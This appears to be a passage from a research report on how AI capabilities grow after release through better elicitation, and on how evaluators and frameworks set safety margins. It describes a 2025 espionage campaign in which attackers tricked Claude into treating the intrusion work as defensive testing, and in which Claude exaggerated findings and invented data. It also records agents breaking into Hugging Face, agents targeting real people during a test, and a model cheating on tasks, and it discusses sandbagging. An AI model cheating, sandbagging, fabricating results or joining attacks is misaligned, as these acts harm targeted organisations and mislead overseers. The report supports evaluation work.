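One sceptic proposed testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with the best possible elicitation. Researchers would keep an old model's weights and give it current scaffolds and larger budgets. They would have to elicit the new model equally well, or the comparison would favour the old one. They would also have to avoid training the old model on a new model's answers, because that could add capabilities rather than reveal existing ones.

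GPT-3.5 came close to passing a narrow version of the test in 2023, when the LATS scaffold raised its score above that of unaided GPT-4 on short programming problems, though it used far more compute at run time. But more recently, a year of updates to one scaffold made almost no difference on familiar coding tasks. Older models also tend to gain less from large token budgets than newer ones.

Even a clear failure would not show that old safety records are sound. Suppose a model had a time horizon of 3 hours at release, better elicitation raises it to 9, and the newest model reaches 40. The old model clearly fails the test. But if a certain attack takes an expert 8 hours, the old model may now be able to carry it out, and its original safety record would not reflect that. The test also becomes harder to pass when new models improve faster, even if old models gain as much as before.

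### Records built from published studies

The public learns of discoveries about models partly through published research, which often describes models that were already behind the best when researchers tested them. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

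The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this scale. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year. These figures come from a September 2026 revision. An earlier version, which Starace cites, found a median lag of 10.85 points in an audit of 4,766 papers.

The size of the lag is much less certain than its direction, because only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave the date of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay gave a median lag of 14.84 points, and assuming a year gave 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median lag was 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may be more careful to choose current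 models, so that figure may understate the lag in the literature as a whole.

This lag compares two different models, so it is not itself an elicitation gap, but the papers also have an elicitation problem. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that could use tools disclosed whether the model had access to any. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such omissions can add up with an example of nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance. If the effects are independent, the nine together preserve only 39%. In practice the settings interact, and a good choice of one can make up for a bad choice of another.

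About half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested, so someone who reads that AI fails at a task may not realize that the study used an outdated model without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change. They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the best available, but they did not find this.

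The audit did not cover safety tests. Organisations such as METR and AISI often test models around the time of release, so their reports should be less out of date. But if someone claimed that hundreds of published studies had found no dangerous capability in AI, most of that evidence would come from weaker models, and few of the studies would describe the settings they used. A study can support the safety record of a particular model only if it reports the version, the date and how the researchers elicited the model's performance.

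### What the tools added in the 2025 espionage campaign

A cyber espionage operation that combined a public model with outside tools provides some evidence about concealed use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations. The company detected it that September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

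Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The group itself built a scaffold that connected Claude to them, divided up the work and kept track of it between sessions. Anthropic describes this development as "integration rather than novel capabilities". The tools let Claude act on computer systems, and the scaffold combined many separate actions into a long operation that needed little human attention.

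Guru and colleagues later compared the group with the other accounts in their study. The group received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. It used 30 attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the scaffold set the campaign apart. An evaluator who had tested the model on each technique separately could therefore have underestimated what it would do in the whole operation.

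This is a judgement about one case, and nobody has measured how much the scaffold contributed by running the same model on comparable targets without the scaffold. The attackers were well resourced, and they tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive testing, which made it willing to help but no more capable. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so people had to check its results. Anthropic did not name the version of Claude in its report, so outsiders can't work out how long after release the group reached this level.

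The method then spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now worked in a similar way. Publicly available software reproduced much of the scaffolding. Anthropic chose the most notable cases for the report, and Claude had improved since the first campaign, so the spread can't be attributed entirely to better elicitation. Still, a technique that a well-funded group had to build for itself in 2025 was available to individuals within a year.

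### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 ended any claim that AI agents had an incident-free record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, though AISI found no resulting harm.

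Both incidents happened in evaluations, so they do not by themselves show that a model became more capable after release. Some of the OpenAI agents ran on an internal model. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, a configuration that the public could not buy. The incidents are evidence of what agents will do under such conditions and how long it can take people to notice.

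### Time since release and the quality of reporting

The longer people use a model, the more likely they are to expose a hidden capability, but the rate depends on how many capable people are looking and how many of them report what they find. Suppose skilled users discover a certain capability λ times a month on average, independently of one another, and a share r of these discoveries becomes public. The chance of at least one public report within t months is:

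1 − e^(−λrt)

The table gives this chance for one discovery a month.

| Months since release | If 1 discovery in 20 becomes public | If half become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 39% |
| 6 | 26% | 95% |
| 12 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 24 | 70% | Above 99.9% |

With these numbers, two years of poor reporting are no more likely to reveal a capability than ten weeks of good reporting. If people would report the capability when they found it, the chance of revealing it plays the same role as q, the probability that the record would have exposed a dangerous model.

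In practice, discovery rates change over time. Many users move to newer models, so the search for capabilities in the old model slows down while new elicitation methods keep appearing. If most people abandoned a two-year-old model after eight months, its record mainly covers eight months of use with the methods of that time. An open-weight model may keep a small group of dedicated users for years, but they may not publish what they learn.

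Reports also take time to appear. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and published its full account in November. Its September 2026 report includes activity it had disrupted as early as December 2025. The latest months of a clean record may therefore be missing problems that somebody has found but not yet announced.

Evaluators can also be late to notice problems. AISI had no system designed to monitor its test as it ran, and learned of the incident when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a problem with a fictional company name in one of its evaluations, which Irregular discovered only recently.

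A report's independence matters as well as its speed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. The investigators were allowed to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted. Without such a statement, readers of a company's incident report can't tell whether few incidents occurred or the company removed some from the report.

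A year of wide public use is strong evidence that a coding model has no large, easy gains left that the methods of that year could have revealed. It is much weaker evidence about skills that only a few hundred experts could test, or that only attackers would pay to develop. For those skills, extra months of ordinary use add little evidence, so evaluators have to search for gains themselves.

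## How evaluators allow for later gains

Evaluators can prepare for later gains by trying hard to bring them out before release and by taking precautions while a model's measured capability is still below the dangerous level. Most published procedures include some of both, because even a thorough search will miss something.

### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's guidelines aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. The evaluator need only do the basic part of that work, then judge how easily somebody could fix each remaining failure.

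The basic part includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. The scaffold must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and handle tasks too long for its context window. If the model or the scaffold has several versions, the evaluator uses whichever performs best.

The evaluator then improves the agent on one group of tasks, the development set, and measures it on another, the test set. To improve the agent, the evaluator finds the most important causes of failure on the development set, tries to remove them by training the model or changing the scaffold, and repeats. The evaluator can stop after dealing with every major cause, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the agent fits the development tasks too closely.

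Besides spurious and real failures, METR recognises trade-offs, where an easy fix for one kind of task may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others.

On the test set, the evaluator corrects every spurious failure by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, by patching the run and continuing, or by counting the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator can correct trade-offs in the same way, or work on them only in the development set and count any that remain as failures.

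How the evaluator sorts failures into real and spurious can change the result. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 test tasks. If the evaluator decides that 15 of the failures are spurious, the score rises from 40% to 55%. If a reviewer then decides that ten of those 15 were real, it falls to 45%. METR wants a written explanation of every failed run, so that a third party can check the sorting against the transcripts. It also suggests trying the procedure on a familiar reference model, or on a password-locked one, to see whether the procedure recovers the performance that the evaluator knows the model is capable of.

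At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR doesn't ask them to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week. It recommends checking both declarations later, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected capability with what agents actually achieve.

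### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for designing and reporting elicitation experiments. The institute wrote it because methods were inconsistent and often failed to transfer between models or tasks. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, in which test material gets into the data used to improve the agent.

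The checklist has researchers share negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Negative results also help anyone setting a safety margin, because a forecaster who saw only the techniques that worked would overestimate how much the next one is likely to add.

Under both procedures, evaluators find and fix obvious failures. METR gives more detailed rules for the failures that remain, while the institute focuses more on who might try to elicit a model's capabilities. Attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A score from several cooperating copies of a model is therefore weak evidence of what a novice with a chatbot could do, but it may be a fair guide to what a well-funded group could do.

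The institute also sees elicitation experiments as a possible way to forecast capabilities, because what a current model can do with a great deal of help may indicate what later models will do without it.

### Setting a safety margin

A test describes a model on the day of the test, so evaluators need to allow for gains before the next one. If D is the dangerous level of capability and G is the largest factor by which they expect capability to grow before they test again, they should act once the model reaches:

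action level = D / G

To act might mean adding safeguards, restricting access or delaying the release.

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if its 50% time horizon on hacking tasks reached 24 hours. The developer tests every six months and expects better elicitation to lengthen a model's horizon at most threefold in that time, so it acts when a test shows a horizon of 8 hours.

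A model that measures 6 hours passes, because a threefold gain would take it only to 18 hours. A model that measures 10 hours fails, even though it is less than halfway to the dangerous level, because it could reach 30 hours before the next test. Frequent tests let a developer use a smaller margin. If the developer tested only once a year and gains continued at the same rate, G would be 9 and the action level would fall to 2 hours 40 minutes.

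The developer also has to allow for measurement error. If the 6-hour estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12 hours, the upper end is already above the action level, so a cautious developer would act on that model too.

Weak elicitation during the test also calls for a larger margin. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger token budget lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold. If the developer in the example had tested with the smaller budget, an attacker with the larger one could exceed the threefold margin on the first day without any new method.

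Davidson and his coauthors proposed a similar buffer in Epoch AI's 2023 survey of enhancements. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, can be used to estimate roughly how large the buffer should be. If developers expect one technique to improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the buffer must be at least fivefold. Two such techniques whose gains multiplied fully would require a 25-fold buffer.

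Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the margin has to cover gains for as long as people might use the model, which could be many years.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used a time-horizon forecast to judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by acquiring resources and keeping themselves running without human control.

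METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. To project future horizons, it resampled its data many times, each time getting a possible horizon for this model and a possible growth rate for OpenAI's models. It started each projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had used similarly capable models internally before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date.

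This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the central estimate. METR thought most reasonable extrapolations from its data would stay below 20 hours, and it judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger. An agent at that level would fail about half of the tasks that take an expert 20 hours. To speed up research tenfold, agents would need to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because checking code in detail can take more than a tenth as long as writing it.

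METR also tested how much its own choices affected the estimate:

| Treatment of the results | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

With both changes, the upper end of the confidence interval was 17.4 hours. A six-month projection from that figure would probably have passed 20 hours. METR considered the cheating unambiguous and thought those runs should count as failures, so this version is deliberately generous to the model. Still, much of the margin can depend on how evaluators score a few runs. METR had reclassified only 14 runs, about 4% of those it checked for cheating.

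The forecast was about new models OpenAI might develop, so it is only indirect evidence about later gains in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. It probably allows for those gains too, unless better elicitation improves an old model faster than OpenAI improves its new ones. METR also excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power from the forecast, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

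METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify them and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

### Bounds on people and bounds on the model

Evaluators can use elicitation to estimate the most that people could make a model do, or the most that the model might do in conditions that testing did not cover. These two upper bounds depend on different assumptions.

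A red team at least as capable as the attackers can set a bound on what people could do with the model, but the bound holds only while the deployment stays the same. When scaffolds and training methods improve, the developer can divide the deployment into short periods and repeat the test in each one. The red team can keep up with small groups of attackers because it can use the same newly published methods. Repeated testing works only while the weights are secure, because the developer must be able to respond if a new test shows danger.

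A bound on the model itself has to allow for the chance that an unfamiliar situation will bring out behaviour the test did not. It also has to allow for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A better red team doesn't solve this problem if the model hides its ability from every tester.

Evaluators often begin with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones. Its score can serve as an upper bound only if the evaluator has thought of all the likely reasons for underperformance, the training removes most of them, and the rest are unlikely. The training will probably remove a general reluctance to cause harm, which would show up in many training examples. It might not correct a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tests.

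Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works if a model that would underperform on the test also underperforms in training, and if training penalises and removes that behaviour. Suppose an evaluator trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, training will not remove the sandbagging.

The training signal can also be too weak, as it often was when researchers trained password-locked models on poor examples. With reinforcement learning, a model might avoid trying its best strategy, so training never rewards that strategy. People can counter this by telling the model which strategies to try, but they have to think of the strategies first.

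METR searched 81 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max transcripts that included the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none. The AI monitor it used had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR called its evidence weak, but the model's score also fitted the trend from earlier models and the results of other benchmarks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model can and does sandbag, OpenAI can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or replace the test result with a cautious upper estimate.

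### Company frameworks and the EU code

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set specific numbers for many of these precautions. It called for new tests after every three months of improved methods, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, and used a sixfold buffer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

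Anthropic had trouble meeting these numbers. After the first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff needed the time to improve elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its methods. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

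In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with general requirements and doubled the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had made staff prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the six-month interval. A new or existing model needed full tests once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated, or once it performed as if its training compute had grown fourfold. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better unit. Its researchers had to test models without the safety training that could hide dangerous skills, and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker might use. They also had to informally forecast how much results would improve before the next full test.

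Anthropic's 2025 policy accounted for the possibility that people would fine-tune or steal a model in the months after testing. It covered methods available to a moderately resourced group but excluded "surprising advances". If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has a trigger based on accumulated methods. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, and must include evidence about their capabilities. Anthropic can analyse similar models together. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30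 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number. As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. It faced such a decision in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for capabilities at that level even during development.

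Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds the margin into its tests. The company sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It tries to test models with the scaffolds and run-time compute that people are likely to use. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the thresholds. If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the critical level, the company may also change the threshold to keep the margin appropriate.

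The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Companies can use the code or other means to show that they comply with the underlying law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

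The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that companies following the code must do a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests throughout a model's life. The safety margin must reflect gaps and limitations in the company's evaluations, so a company that tested with a small token budget or a poor scaffold would have a reason to set a larger margin.

| Framework | Elicitation | Margin | Tests or reports after release |
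|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | 1% of compute | Sixfold buffer | Every three months of improved methods |
| Anthropic (2025) | What realistic attackers could achieve | Informal forecast up to the next full test | Every six months of improved methods, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic (2026) | Evidence in each risk report | No fixed number | Risk report every three to six months |
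| OpenAI | One round counts as a lower bound | No fixed number | Decision every six months on updating reports for its most capable models |
| Google DeepMind | Likely scaffolds and run-time compute | Alert thresholds | Full assessment of new versions if a rise in capability could undermine the case for release |
| EU code | At least state of the art | Reflects gaps in evaluations | Lighter tests throughout the model's life |

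The newer company rules are more flexible and should lead to fewer rushed tests, but compliance is much harder to check. An outsider could easily check whether Anthropic had tested within three months or used a sixfold buffer, but not whether a company chose an "appropriate" margin.

### Guesswork, cost and time

Any margin is partly a guess, as Anthropic found with its sixfold buffer. In the invented example, expecting a twofold gain instead of a threefold one would raise the action level from 8 hours to 12, so a model at 10 hours would pass.

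Evaluators who leave out the margin are still guessing, because they are in effect assuming that nothing will improve. They can replace part of the guess with measurements by testing at several token budgets. If capability is still rising at the largest budget, the margin has to cover gains from larger budgets as well as from new methods. Evaluators can also publish their forecast, as METR did for April 2026, and compare it with later results.

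Strong elicitation takes a lot of work. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could follow the guidelines in its *Resources* within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures may require a great deal of labour. Companies now release models too often to do this every time. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests for frequent releases and occasionally checks those tests with deeper investigations. This saves effort, but automated tests that elicit too little may miss the models that need a deeper investigation.

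Outside evaluators have even less time. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while users had months to try it after its release. Eight days after METR received a first version of the model, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final version and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

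Better access can make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI let METR see the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. Evaluators can also test versions without safeguards, which most users never get. A few weeks with such a version could reveal more about a skill that safeguards normally block than a year of ordinary use would.

Deeper access also matters for the most capable internal versions, because a company may use them for months before the public sees them. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for outside reviewers to read nearly unredacted risk reports and comment on them publicly. It requires this review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, though the trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times.

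Anthropic also plans to develop its internal red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, so this comparison would measure the strength of the safeguards, not the model's underlying skill. But a similar comparison could show whether a company's own testers elicit more from a model than its users do.

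Strong elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The model may have seen the answers in training, a faulty test may give credit for a wrong answer, or an evaluator may dismiss a real failure as spurious. METR found that agents often do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. For example, models that could solve hour-long programming tasks made disastrous mistakes while stocking a vending machine. An exaggerated result can lead a company to restrict a useful model for no benefit.

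Evaluators need to correct these errors without explaining away every alarming result. METR therefore recommends excluding a task as memorised only if there is specific evidence beyond a high score, such as long passages copied from a published solution. It also helps to report separate results for attackers with different skills and budgets, so that readers don't assume any user could achieve a result that required a million dollars of fine-tuning.

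Retesting old models would show whether the original margins were large enough, but current rules don't consistently require it. Anthropic's risk reports cover old models while they remain publicly available, but grouping similar models may leave little detail about each one. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports, but only for its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. For older models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its earlier judgement.

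A better scaffold built by outsiders could provide such grounds, but only if the company notices it and tries it on the old model. Google DeepMind does a full reassessment mainly when it has a more capable new version, although it also monitors models after release. Retesting a few old models on a fixed set of tasks, with each year's best scaffolds and budgets, would cost much less than a full assessment. Evaluators could then use the measured gains when they set the next margin.
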